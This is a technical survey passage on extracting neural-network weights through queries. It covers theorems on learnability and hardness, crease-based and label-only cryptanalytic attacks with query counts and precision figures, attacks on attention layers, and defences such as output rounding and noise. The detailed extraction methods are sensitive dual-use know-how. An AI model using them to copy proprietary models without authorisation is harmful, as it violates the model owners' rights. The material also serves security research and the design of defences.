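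The second assumption is learning with errors. The secret is a vector w of whole numbers, and each example is a random vector x with the value of w·x plus a small error, modulo q. Chen and colleagues state only that some constant number of hidden layers is enough. Ding, Jain and Komargodski (2026), in *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH*, point out that earlier low-depth lattice constructions needed a more structured version of the problem and errors smaller than q by more than a polynomial factor, both of which make the assumption stronger. Their construction uses standard learning with errors and a polynomial factor, but its depth grows like the logarithm of the key length, so the lift would turn it into hard networks with a logarithmic number of hidden layers.

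### Recovering two hidden layers

Daniely and Granot prove a positive result for two hidden layers. Let y be the vector of first-layer outputs, yᵢ = σ(wᵢ·x − bᵢ). The second layer applies ReLUs to weighted sums of the yᵢ, and F is a weighted sum of the results. Their algorithm recovers F exactly under three conditions:

- The network is in general position.
- The first layer has at most d units.
- A small change in any one yᵢ always changes F.

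The third condition fails, for example, if all second-layer units are off at some input. Daniely and Granot prove that it holds for most weights if the second layer has at least 3.5 times as many units as the first. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, the widths of the two layers, and log(1/δ), where δ again measures how far the network is from certain coincidences.

The new difficulty is to tell which layer a crease belongs to. Consider

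F(x₁, x₂) = σ(y₁ + y₂ − 1) + σ(y₁ + 2y₂ + 1), with y₁ = σ(x₁) and y₂ = σ(x₂).

This network is too symmetrical to be in general position, but it has the right geometry. The first-layer creases are the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, which run all the way across the plane. In the second layer, the second unit is always on, and the first unit switches where y₁ + y₂ = 1. From below, this crease follows the line x₁ = 1 up to (1, 0), turns diagonally to (0, 1), and then runs left along x₂ = 1. It bends where it meets a first-layer crease because the formula for y changes there.

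Suppose the learner has found a critical point at (1, −1) and measured the line x₁ = 1 through it. To test this line, it moves along it to the other side of another known crease, for example to (1, 1), and checks whether F still has a break:

F(0.9, 1) = 4.8, F(1, 1) = 5, F(1.1, 1) = 5.2.

The steps are equal, so there is no break and the line does not belong to the first layer. For the line x₁ = 0, found at (0, −1), a test at (0, 2) gives

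F(−0.1, 2) = 6, F(0, 2) = 6, F(0.1, 2) = 6.2.

The break is still there, so the learner keeps this line. In general, it tests each candidate against every other crease on its list. A second-layer crease fails the test at some first-layer crease, and the list contains every first-layer crease. The learner chooses the test points at random so that they are unlikely to land on an unrelated crease.

The learner must also find the active side of each first-layer unit, because the linear correction that worked for one hidden layer does not work here. It starts on the crease of unit i and takes a small step each way along a direction perpendicular to all the other first-layer weight vectors. Only yᵢ can change, and it changes only on the active side. The third condition ensures that F changes too. In the example, F(0, −1) and F(−0.1, −1) are both 1, while F(0.1, −1) is 1.1, so the first unit is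 active for positive x₁. This test needs linearly independent weight vectors, so the first layer can have at most d units.

Finally, the learner removes the first layer. For any y with nonnegative entries, it can solve a system of linear equations to find an input x that the first layer maps to y. The answer at x is then the value of the rest of the network at y. The learner can therefore query the value of a one-hidden-layer network on nonnegative inputs, and Daniely and Granot's other theorem covers this case.

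Removing layers can be harder in practice. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that some units in trained image classifiers are practically impossible to switch off without a number of queries exponential in the network's depth.

This result does not contradict the lower bound, which starts at six hidden layers. The lifted networks also show why the width condition matters. For each input coordinate, the ramp and the penalty together have breaks at −2δ, −δ, δ and 2δ, so the first layer has four units per coordinate. None of these units depends on the key, so a learner could write down the whole first layer without any queries. But it couldn't control what the next layer receives, because it has only d input coordinates to set 4d first-layer outputs, and any input that gives a ramp a fractional value also raises the penalty to at least 1.

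### Why the gap is hard to close

There is no comparable algorithm for three, four or five hidden layers, and no proof of hardness with queries either. For two hidden layers, the case of a wide first layer is also open.

Because of the lift, a polynomial-time query learner for all networks with five hidden layers would prove that three layers of threshold gates can't compute a pseudorandom function. Using the lift to prove that five hidden layers are hard would require constructing a pseudorandom function with three layers of threshold gates. Chen and colleagues note that whether such a function exists is a longstanding open question. There are candidates with three layers of gates that can also count modulo a fixed number, but they rest on less widely believed assumptions.

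The type of gate matters as well as the depth. Circuits with a constant number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute pseudorandom functions, since a quasi-polynomial-time test can tell their functions from random ones. *Separating Circuits* (2021) explains how complexity theorists use such tests to prove limits on what these circuits can compute. They look for an easily checked property that almost all functions have but functions computed by the circuits lack. This strategy cannot work for a class that contains pseudorandom functions, because the check would distinguish them from random ones. Under standard assumptions, constant-depth threshold circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, which helps explain why so little is known about their limits.

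### Two hidden layers from random examples

Learning becomes hard at a much smaller depth when the learner sees only random examples. Daniely and Vardi proved that networks with three hidden layers are hard to learn under Gaussian inputs, assuming there are secure pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. Chen and colleagues reduced this to two hidden layers, using a problem called learning with rounding. Its labels are w·x modulo q, rounded to one of p evenly spaced levels, so they contain no random error.

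This function depends on x only through the whole number w·x, which takes polynomially many values, so Chen and colleagues can use a different lift that adds only one hidden layer. Their result holds for exact labels, while Li and colleagues' comparable proof for one hidden layer needs slight noise. But their result requires the learner to reach an error of one over a polynomial, and it assumes that learning with rounding is hard even for algorithms that take slightly more than polynomial time.

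The assumption also had a weakness. When q is polynomial, known proofs that learning with rounding is as hard as learning with errors need a limit, fixed in advance, on the number of examples. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) removed this limit by changing the rounding rule. In Qian's problem, the secret is a vector s of N numbers modulo a prime q, and each input is a random matrix M. To compute the label, a fixed rule takes combinations of the entries of v = Ms modulo q, divides each combination by q, rounds down, and adds the results modulo q.

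A network with two hidden layers can compute these labels, divided by q, on a finite grid of inputs. If certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers in the worst case, no polynomial-time learner, even a quantum one, can reach a mean squared error of 1/100 from uniformly random exact examples. Always guessing the mean gives an error of about 1/12. The reduction from the lattice problems has a computer-checked proof.

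Qian's theorem covers only random examples, and a short calculation shows that queries break the function completely. Suppose the learner makes all rows of M zero except the first two. Then v₁ and v₂ are the only nonzero entries of v, and if v₂ is not zero, the sum before reduction modulo q is

- −2 if v₂ is less than v₁;
- −1 otherwise.

To find s₁, the learner puts 1 in the first column of the first row and b in the first column of the second row, with zeros elsewhere. Then v₁ = s₁ and v₂ = bs₁ modulo q. If s₁ is not zero, then as b runs from 1 to q − 1, v₂ takes each value from 1 to q − 1 exactly once. Of these values, s₁ − 1 are less than s₁, so s₁ is one more than the number of −2 answers. If s₁ is zero, every answer is zero. Finding the whole secret takes N(q − 1) queries, which is polynomial.

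Cryptographers call such a function a weak pseudorandom function, meaning it looks random at random inputs but not necessarily at chosen ones. This distinction matters less for deeper circuits, because Ding and colleagues prove that any weak pseudorandom function of logarithmic depth can be turned into one that looks random even at chosen inputs and still has logarithmic depth.

In this construction, the secret consists of a starting key and several lists of random inputs. An input x selects one entry from each list. The new function evaluates the weak function at the first entry using the starting key, uses the output as the key for the second entry, and continues through the lists. An attacker can choose x, but the weak function receives only random inputs. Each key's length is about the square root of the previous key's length, so each evaluation has about half the depth of the one before.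 All the evaluations together therefore have at most about twice the depth of the first.

This doesn't work at constant depth, because a fixed number of polynomial-length lists gives only polynomially many choices of x, and a learner could query them all. The number of lists therefore has to grow, though extremely slowly, and the depth grows with it.

### Attention layers

Some deeper or more complicated models have structure that makes them easy to learn with queries. Attention is the part of a Transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence. In the simplest version, with a single head, the input is a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_N and the output is

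α₁(v·x₁) + … + α_N(v·x_N),

where the weights αᵢ are proportional to exp(xᵢ·Wx_N) and add up to 1. The learner has to find the vector v and the d-by-d matrix W.

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, do this exactly with about d² queries, as long as v is not zero. For a sequence of length one, the only weight is 1 and the answer is v·x₁, so d queries reveal v. The learner then queries sequences of length two, with eⱼ + u in the first position and eⱼ in the second, where eⱼ has a one in position j and zeros elsewhere. The answer is

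vⱼ + α(u·v), with α = 1/(1 + e^(−u·Weⱼ)).

If vⱼ = 1, u·v = 2 and the answer is 2.5, then α = 0.75 and u·Weⱼ = ln 3. Each answer gives a linear equation for column j of W, and d equations determine the column. The learner can always compute the input of the sigmoid in this formula from its output, which is impossible for a ReLU that is off. This is less reliable with inexact answers, because the inverse of the sigmoid changes very quickly near 0 and 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore choose u to keep α away from both values.

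With several heads, the output is a sum of such terms, and the learner sees only the total. Two heads with the same matrix W always assign the same weights, so no query can separate them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, show that everything else can be recovered. Their learner queries one copy of q + tu followed by m copies of q, and subtracts the answer for q alone. For H heads, the difference is

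c₁r₁/(m + r₁) + … + c_H r_H/(m + r_H),

where r_h = exp(tu·W_h q) and c_h = tu·v_h. As a function of m, this has a separate pole at −r_h for each head. The poles therefore do the job that creases do in a ReLU network. The values for m = 1, …, 2H determine the whole function, and so every r_h and c_h. Further queries with sums of the chosen vectors show which values belong to the same head.

The total is 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or 131,057 for eight heads and d = 64. The theorem assumes exact answers, and Kim and Kim prove that when two heads are very similar, small errors in the answers can cause arbitrarily large errors in the weights.

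Both papers also consider a Transformer in which a ReLU network without biases follows the attention layer. Negating every input vector leaves the attention weights unchanged and reverses the sign of each ReLU's input. Since the ReLU σ satisfies σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, subtracting the answer to the negated query from the answer to the original removes the ReLUs and leaves a plain attention model. The learner can recover this model first and then turn to the ReLU network.

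### Convex polynomial networks

*Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers networks of any fixed depth when the activation is tᵏ for an even k of at least 4. The networks have no biases, each layer is narrower than the one before, and all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. Such a network is a convex function of its input, so along any line it can fall and then rise, but not oscillate.

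A network of fixed depth can already be learned in polynomial time, because it is a polynomial of fixed degree and the learner can solve for its coefficients. But with three hidden layers and k = 4, the degree is 64 and the number of coefficients grows like d⁶⁴. For a network with L − 1 hidden layers, the method of Tang and colleagues replaces the exponent k^(L−1) with L² plus a term proportional to L.

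The method starts from the set of inputs where F is at most 1. This set is convex, so a random walk that uses queries to stay inside it can produce nearly uniform samples in polynomial time. Because the activation is even, flipping the sign of the input to any one first-layer unit does not change F, so averages of products between different units are zero. The learner computes two matrices of averages, one from the inputs and one from the gradients, and their joint eigenvectors give the first-layer weights. This requires a condition that keeps the eigenvalues separated.

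To reach the next layer, the learner has to find an input that produces a given vector of first-layer outputs, which means taking kth roots. Later steps of this inversion can require roots of negative numbers, which are not real when k is even, so Tang and colleagues use complex inputs. The learner can query only real vectors, but F is a polynomial in which every term has the same degree, so the learner can calculate F at a complex point from a few real queries. It then repeats the sampling for the next layer.

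## How do real extraction attacks compare with the theorems?

In experiments on trained networks with one hidden layer, the crease-based method recovers 100,000 weights almost to the last digit with a few million queries. No theorem guarantees that these attacks succeed on every network, and they depend on conditions that deployed models seldom meet.

### Experiments with one hidden layer

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish exact recovery from two weaker goals. The first is a copy that performs the same task well, which can be enough to make it useful. The second is a high-fidelity copy, which gives the same labels as the original, including the wrong ones. Training a copy on the original's answers usually doesn't achieve high fidelity. In one test with pictures of clothing, even a copy made with the original's whole training set agreed with the original on only 93.4% of test images, because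 random choices during training lead to different networks.

They therefore measured the weights directly. They trained networks with 16 to 512 hidden units on handwritten digits (784 inputs) and on small colour photographs (3,072 inputs), five networks of each size. For digit networks with 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 weights, the copies agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 weights (128 units), the copies disagreed with the originals on two images. The attack took about twelve queries per weight, or from 150,000 queries for the smallest of these digit networks to 1.2 million for the largest.

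A copy can match the original network's labels and still have large errors in its weights. About one slope measurement in 10,000 went wrong, which makes roughly ten wrong weights in a network with 100,000. The attack computes each unit's bias from its weights and a point on the crease, so a wrong weight also makes the bias wrong, which changes the unit's output wherever the unit is on. To repair this, Jagielski and colleagues kept the recovered weight vectors and trained only a correction to the biases and a new output layer. The repair raised one bad copy of a 128-unit network from 80% agreement on labels to 99.75%. The algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka also ends with a fit to data.

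Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, made the measurements far more precise. They compared both attacks on networks with 784 inputs and one output:

| Hidden units | Attack | Queries | Largest weight error | Bound on output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Jagielski and colleagues | 300,000 | 0.3 | 23 |
| 32 | Carlini and colleagues | 600,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
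| 128 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 0.3 | 34 |
| 128 | Carlini and colleagues | 3 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The last column gives a bound on the error over a wide range of inputs, most of which look nothing like a digit. A copy can therefore have an error bound of 34 and still label almost every test image correctly. Extracting the larger network took less than an hour.

Most of the gain comes from a refinement step. Measuring a slope magnifies rounding errors, so the first estimate of a weight has only five or six correct digits. Carlini and colleagues then use the estimated unit to predict many points on its crease. They search near each prediction for a point actually on the crease, then solve linear equations for the hyperplane through the corrected points. These points can be far apart, so small errors in their positions hardly tilt the hyperplane. Some searches find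 a neighbouring crease instead, so the fitting method has to tolerate outliers. Refinement reduced the relative error in the weights from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better.

The output errors in the table are upper bounds because the exact maximum is hard to compute. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks agree on every string of bits is NP-hard, even with access to all the weights. Their proof uses the three-unit bump. Given some whole numbers and a target, they build a network that adds the numbers selected by the input bits and has its bump at the target. The network differs from the zero function only if some selection adds up to the target, and deciding whether such a selection exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

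Carlini and colleagues instead match each recovered unit with an original one and compute how much the differences in weights can change the output. For some networks the matching failed even though the outputs agreed to about 13 decimal places. They suspected that changes other than reordering and rescaling can leave a network's function unchanged. They did not identify the cause, but it may be reversals of the kind that Ramakrishnan later classified.

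For 784 inputs, 128 units and a regularity δ of one millionth, the method of Daniely and Granot needs about 110,000 queries. Jagielski and colleagues used about 11 times as many, and Carlini and colleagues about 27 times as many. The attacks use more partly because they work with rounded numbers. Both also measure the size of each weight first and then use more queries to find its sign, and the attack by Carlini and colleagues uses further queries for the refinement. The algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka needs far more work, with ten billion or more intervals, because it comes with a guarantee for every network, which the attacks lack.

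### Why trained networks forgive the shortcuts

Neither attack has a safeguard against units that nearly coincide or cancel, and both use the search rules that can miss breaks. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that extending two linear pieces until they meet can produce a false match, but call this failure "pathological" and report that it does not happen in practice.

The shape of the tested networks explains much of this. Jagielski and colleagues tested only networks with at least 100 more inputs than hidden units and found no linear dependence among the weight vectors. Linearly independent weight vectors rule out repeated slopes.

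Training also leaves much of the initial randomness in place. For example, some pixels at the edge of the image are black in every training digit, so ordinary gradient descent leaves the weights on them at their random starting values, which helps to prevent exact coincidences.

Breaks that lie too close together are also rare. If the weight vectors are perpendicular, as random vectors in 784 dimensions nearly are, the biases are zero, and u and v are Gaussian, then the breaks of two units on the line u + tv lie within a small distance r of each other with probability about r/π. A network with 128 units has 8,128 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with breaks less than one millionth apart is about 0.003, and 64-bit arithmetic can separate breaks much closer than one millionth.

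False matches are also less likely because the classifiers of Jagielski and colleagues return ten scores for each query, and a false match would have to occur in all ten at once. The attacks assume that the attacker knows the width, so an attacker who finds only 127 of 128 units knows that one is missing and can search along another line.

These reasons apply to networks trained in the usual way, with fewer units than inputs. We can conclude little from them about wide layers or heavily pruned networks, and nothing about a network that its owner designed to defeat the search. Five networks of each size are also too few to estimate how often rare failures occur. If an attack did miss a narrow bump, a test on ordinary images would probably not reveal it.

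### Deeper networks and unknown widths

In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Carlini and colleagues claim 100 times fewer queries than earlier work, but that reduction appears only with more than one hidden layer. For a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten units, they used 65,000 queries, while the earlier attack of Rolnick and Kording needed four million. On a network with hidden layers of 20 units, the earlier attack failed all ten times, and the new one succeeded with 140,000 queries.

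In deeper networks, the main obstacle was finding the active side of each unit. Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested their polynomial-time method for this on a photograph classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights. Finding the sides took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) then recovered both weights and sides in one complete attack, but only on networks with at most 100 hidden units in two layers. Most of the time now went into recovering the weight vectors rather than finding the sides.

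None of this can be extended to a theorem about recovering every deeper network exactly. Jagielski and colleagues show that a network with two hidden layers can output zero except when each of k chosen inputs falls within its own narrow range. If every input has 256 possible values, an attacker may need 256ᵏ queries to find the exception, or about 10²⁴ for k = 10. As with the bump, the exception matters only to someone who wants an exact copy.

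Most attacks also assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and units. This is unnecessary with one hidden layer, because Daniely and Granot's method finds the number of units by counting creases. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) removed the assumption for deeper networks.

Their attack tries widths for a layer, starting from one, and checks for signs that the width is right. One sign comes from the test for the active side. The attacker starts at a critical point of one unit and changes the input to move only that unit's value, first up and then down. If the attacker has found every unit in the layer, the output stays the same in one of the two directions, because the unit is off there. If some units are still missing, the attacker can't hold them fixed, and the output changes in both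 directions.

An attacker can recognise the last hidden layer by how the slope changes when a unit switches. The change is a multiple of the unit's weights, and this multiple is the same everywhere for a unit in the last hidden layer but depends on which later units are on for a unit in an earlier layer. The attacker then tries to write the output as a linear combination of the units found so far, including a version of each that is active on the opposite side. In a network whose last hidden layer had ten units, the fitting error stayed above 0.0002 with fewer than ten units and dropped to 4 × 10⁻¹³ at ten. For a network with only one hidden layer, this fitting test alone would be enough to find the width.

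Shen and colleagues recovered the correct architecture of every network they tested, all with two or three hidden layers. Their largest reported example has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and ten outputs. The faster version of the attack recovered it in 44 minutes with 8.4 million queries and an output error of at most about 10⁻⁸. They also recovered a network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 60 units, where only the slower version works. In three runs of the slower version, they supplied the correct sides themselves so that errors in that step wouldn't affect the result.

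Several of these networks have ten outputs. The outputs share hidden units, so when unit i switches, every output's slope changes by a multiple of the same vector wᵢ. This gives the attacker ten estimates of the same ratios between weights. It also lets the attacker detect a unit whose outer weight is zero or tiny in one output but not in another. But the extra outputs save few queries on the inner weights, because the attacker still has to take a step along each input.

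Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov considered the ReLU the one assumption their attack could not drop, because the attack relies on linear pieces. By 2026 there were attacks on convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image, and on networks with PReLU activations, which have a nonzero slope on both sides of the crease. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, also list attacks on networks with smooth activations. Attacks have thus begun to cover functions like those in Liu's theorem, but with separate methods for particular activations.

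### When the answer is only a label

All the attacks so far read the network's raw scores. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) ranks interfaces by how much they return. From most to least, an interface can return all the raw scores, the probabilities of all classes, the probabilities of a few top classes, the most likely class with its probability, or only the label.

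Probabilities for all the classes are nearly as useful as raw scores if they have enough digits. Classifiers usually compute them with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities then equals the difference between their scores, so it is linear between creases. Only a quantity added equally to all the scores remains hidden.

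A label reveals much less. Consider a classifier that answers yes when

σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) > 1.

The border between yes and no has the same shape as the bent crease in the previous section. Its corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are where it crosses the creases x₂ = 0 and x₁ = 0. An attacker who sees only labels can't detect a crease in the middle of the yes region, but can follow the border and look for bends. Every label-only attack on ReLU networks in this line of work builds on that idea.

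With two inputs, a bend in the border is a single point, and many lines pass through it, so one bend does not determine the crease. With d inputs, a bend is a flat piece with d − 2 dimensions, while the crease has d − 1. Two different bends on the same crease are enough to determine it, so the border must cross each crease in at least two suitable places.

The labels do not always contain enough information. The classifier that answers yes when

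σ(x₁ − 1) + σ(x₂ − 1) + σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) > 0

gives the same answer as the first one at every input. It has three hidden units instead of two, with creases in different places. No number of label queries could tell an attacker which network is behind the interface. This is an artificial case, because the border runs along the creases of the second network. But it shows that exact recovery from labels needs assumptions that the theorems for numerical answers do not. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge one of them: if a unit does not affect the shape of the border, their attack can't find its weights.

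*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first attack of this kind on ReLU networks, and reports extracting a network with 100,000 weights in several hours on one processor core. The weight count overstates the scale of the result. According to Carlini and colleagues, the tested networks had at most four hidden units, in which case nearly all the weights connected inputs to hidden units. The attack also tried every combination of active sides, so its running time grew exponentially with the number of units.

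Carlini and colleagues then gave a polynomial-time attack. They report extracting a photograph classifier with 3,072 inputs, 832 units in four hidden layers and 935,370 weights and biases. Chen, Tang and colleagues point out that the experiment was not a complete attack from the outside, because it saved time by using slopes and information about which unit had caused a bend, both taken from inside the network. It also left out the time needed to sort about a million bends by unit, which Carlini and colleagues estimated would take weeks.

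Chen and colleagues made the sorting much faster. From each bend they compute an approximate weight vector, and two bends probably belong to the same unit if their vectors are nearly parallel. With 2,000 bends, this took about a minute, while they estimate 847 hours for the earlier method. They then attacked a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units, using only labels:

- The first layer took three minutes and 21 million queries.
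- The second took about four hours and 1.8 billion queries.
- In the third layer they recovered 26 of the 64 units, up to the choice of active side, after nearly five billion queries.

For the large classifier with 3,072 inputs, they recovered the weight vectors of the first layer and 238 of the 256 units in the second. They still used internal access to find the bends, but not for the later steps. On the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits, their label-only attack took under 13 hours and about two billion queries.

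The first layer in the list above has 4,160 weights and biases, so the attack used about 5,000 queries for each. Attacks on one hidden layer that had access to scores needed between 12 and 30 queries for each. Most of this gap exists because a label carries much less information than a score. Locating a point on the border to 50 binary digits takes about 50 labels. Finding the border's direction there takes a similar search along each of the 64 inputs, or about 3,200 labels, and the attacker has to do this on both sides of every bend.

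### Is label-only extraction polynomial?

Carlini and colleagues present their attack as polynomial in queries and time. Ito, Miura and Todo dispute this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, arguing that it assumes the attacker can find enough bends for every unit with a polynomial number of queries. The assumption holds if units switch fairly often, but some units are almost always on.

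A first-layer unit with nonzero weights cannot be on for every input, because its crease divides the input space in two. An attacker who can choose any input can reach both sides. A unit in a later layer receives only nonnegative numbers, so it may never switch. The unit σ(y₁ + 2y₂ + 1) in the previous section's example is always on, so it has no crease.

Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 units in each hidden layer on images of digits and clothing. For the unit that switched least often in each layer, the probability of switching fell exponentially with depth. They then collected a million bends and found that the number from each unit was proportional to how often that unit switched. An attacker who samples inputs will probably need on the order of a billion tries to find a bend from a unit that switches once in a billion inputs.

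An attacker can safely leave out a unit that is almost always off, because its output is nearly always zero, but a unit that is almost always on keeps feeding the next layer. When Ito and colleagues left out one such unit in the ninth layer and tried to recover the units in the tenth, the recovered weight vectors pointed in slightly wrong directions. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but then the error levelled off. It was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the target's width.

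Earlier attackers knew of these units but thought them unimportant. Carlini and colleagues describe them as rare, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their network with eight hidden layers. The evidence that they matter comes from unusually deep networks. These tasks don't need such depth: the 20-layer networks labelled 94.7% of digits correctly, while Jagielski and colleagues' largest one-hidden-layer digit network reached 98.3%. The tests therefore show that the problem can occur in trained networks, but not how often it occurs in useful ones.

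The two sides also disagree less than the title suggests. The polynomial bound holds if every unit switches often enough, but it does not cover networks where some unit in a deep layer almost never switches. For these networks, Ito and colleagues recover the combined effect of the rarely switching units from bends in the next layer. The copy then gives the right answers as long as those units stay in their usual state. This method gives up exact recovery for a copy that is wrong only on very rare inputs, much as the theorem of Chen, Klivans and Meka does for one hidden layer.

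For one hidden layer the dispute hardly matters, because the attacker chooses the layer's inputs directly. The remaining difficulty is that the decision boundary may not cross every crease, the set of inputs where a unit switches on or off. A unit can be active on half of all inputs and still be undetectable if the label never changes near its crease.

### What a deployed model changes

Attacks that read scores need them to be very precise. Take a unit with outer weight 1 and a weight of 0.04 on some input, which is typical for a weight vector of length one with 784 entries. A step of 0.001 along that input changes the output by 0.00004. In 64-bit arithmetic, numbers between 1 and 2 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the attacker can read this change to about eleven digits. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, point out that 16-bit numbers in the same range are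 about 0.001 apart. Rounding would usually erase the change at that spacing. To measure the weight to three digits, the attacker would need a step of about 25, which would cross many creases.

Rounding also happens inside the network. Adding a small number to a large one in 16-bit arithmetic may leave the large one unchanged, so the output changes in small, uneven steps instead of following straight pieces. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the black-box attacks do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks they study. Liu's algorithm tolerates small errors in the answers but needs an impractical number of queries.

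The attacks also choose inputs freely. A random line through a 784-dimensional space soon leaves the range of valid images because some pixel values become negative or very large. An interface that accepts only ordinary 8-bit images allows 256 nonnegative values per pixel, so the search can't query points between those values or reach creases outside their range. Those creases don't affect any valid image, but a copy without them isn't exact on all real-valued inputs.

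The table compares the assumptions. Its last column describes a typical service in the terms used in attack papers, though individual services differ.

| | Theorems for one hidden layer | Extraction experiments | Commercial interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | a number, exact or with a very small error | raw scores, or only labels | a label, perhaps with probabilities |
| Arithmetic | real numbers | usually 64-bit | often 16-bit |
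| Inputs | any real vector | any real vector | valid images, text or other data |
| Network | any width | mostly fully connected, up to 512 units per layer | often larger, with other kinds of layer |
| Known in advance | bounds on the weights, or on how close the creases are | usually the number of layers and units | usually neither |
| Units that nearly coincide | allowed, or excluded by assumption | assumed to be rare | unknown |
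| Support | proof for every network that meets the conditions | tests on a few trained networks | tests of approximate copies |

An attacker who only wants a useful copy of a large model can train one from query responses instead of extracting the model exactly. Jagielski and colleagues used about 140,000 queries to train copies of an image classifier trained on a billion photographs. Their exact attack needed slightly more queries for a digit classifier with 16 hidden units.

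Qaiss and colleagues found the same divide with a different kind of access. They simulated an attacker who takes noiseless measurements of the power consumption of the chip running the network. Building a copy that classified images as well as the original took far fewer measurements than recovering the exact weights. But 200,000 measurements were not enough to build even such a copy of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 21 layers by their count.

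## Can the theory show how to make extraction hard?

Chen and colleagues hoped that understanding why networks are easy to copy would lead to provable safeguards, such as adding noise to the answers or limiting queries. Both make an attack harder, sometimes much harder. But the existing proofs of security cover only exact copying or specially constructed networks, and the main theorem about monitoring is a negative result.

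### Rounding the answers

The crease-based attacks rely on digits that most users never need, so a provider can try rounding them off. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested this in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* by rounding each answer to a multiple of s = 2^(1−N). The 2020 attack of Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov succeeded in eight of nine runs on small networks with N = 64, but failed in all nine with N = 32.

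They then changed the attack. The original takes very small steps, while the new one takes the largest steps that stay inside a cell. It estimates the slope in a direction v from the rounded answers at x + Rv and x − Rv, dividing their difference by 2R. Each answer is off by at most s/2, so the slope is off by at most s/(2R). Suppose the true slope is 0.04 and R is 0.1:

| N | Rounding step s | Largest error in the slope | Average change in outputs |
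|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000006% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 0.008 | 98% | 10⁻³ |

The last column gives the error that Noman and colleagues found rounding adds to the outputs users receive, relative to the size of those outputs. On networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 units, the new attack succeeded in 23 of 24 runs with N between 18 and 32. It succeeded in one of six runs with N = 16 and in none with coarser rounding. Their standard for success was lenient, since the copy's average error could be almost half the average output.

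They conclude that N = 8 is safe, but in their only test with two hidden layers, the copy's error was still only about 11% at N = 8. The safe amount of rounding therefore depends on the network, and they have no proof that any amount is enough.

### Random noise and averaging

A provider can instead add fresh random noise to every answer. If the noise has mean zero and standard deviation τ, averaging m answers to the same query reduces the standard deviation to τ/√m. Reducing it to ν takes about (τ/ν)² repeats per query, times a logarithmic factor to make all the averages accurate at once. Since Liu's algorithm tolerates errors of one over a polynomial, it can still learn every network the theorem covers in polynomial time when the fresh noise is of polynomial size.

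A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. With τ = 0.001, an attack that needs errors of 10⁻⁸ would have to repeat each query ten billion times. Wide steps help here too, because they reduce the number of repeats needed. With the slope and step from the table, noise causes an error of about 18% in one slope measurement, and about 300 repeats reduce this to 1%.

Users who need only the most likely class may not notice the noise. Suppose two classes have scores that differ by Δ, and each score receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. The label changes less than once in a trillion answers when τ is 0.1Δ, and 5% of the time when τ is 0.43Δ. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to choose the noise level. It proves that agreement with the original label always falls as the noise grows, so each target agreement rate corresponds to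 exactly one noise level. It also bounds the accuracy users will get.

Reducing the noise at one input from 0.43Δ to 0.001Δ takes about 185,000 queries. Wang and colleagues prove a query requirement of this kind for recovering the clean scores at a given input, but it does not apply to copying the network, because regression can combine noisy answers from many different inputs without first cleaning any of them.

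*CREDIT* (2026), a method for proving who owns a copied model, also uses Gaussian noise. Its experiments show that averaging is a poor strategy when the number of queries is fixed, because repeating each query m times leaves only 1/m as many different inputs and the trained copy gets worse. This evidence applies to trained copies, which need varied inputs, whereas an attacker who measures weights needs high precision at relatively few points.

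An attacker can't remove noise by averaging repeated queries if the provider always returns the same noise for the same input, as *ADAGE* (2025) suggests for networks that process graphs. But when inputs are real vectors, the attacker can query slightly different points. If the noise changes from point to point, averaging over a small neighbourhood removes it, much as the agnostic learner of Diakonikolas and colleagues smooths its labels. If nearby points share the same noise, the service computes a slightly altered function, and a copy of that function is just as useful to the attacker.

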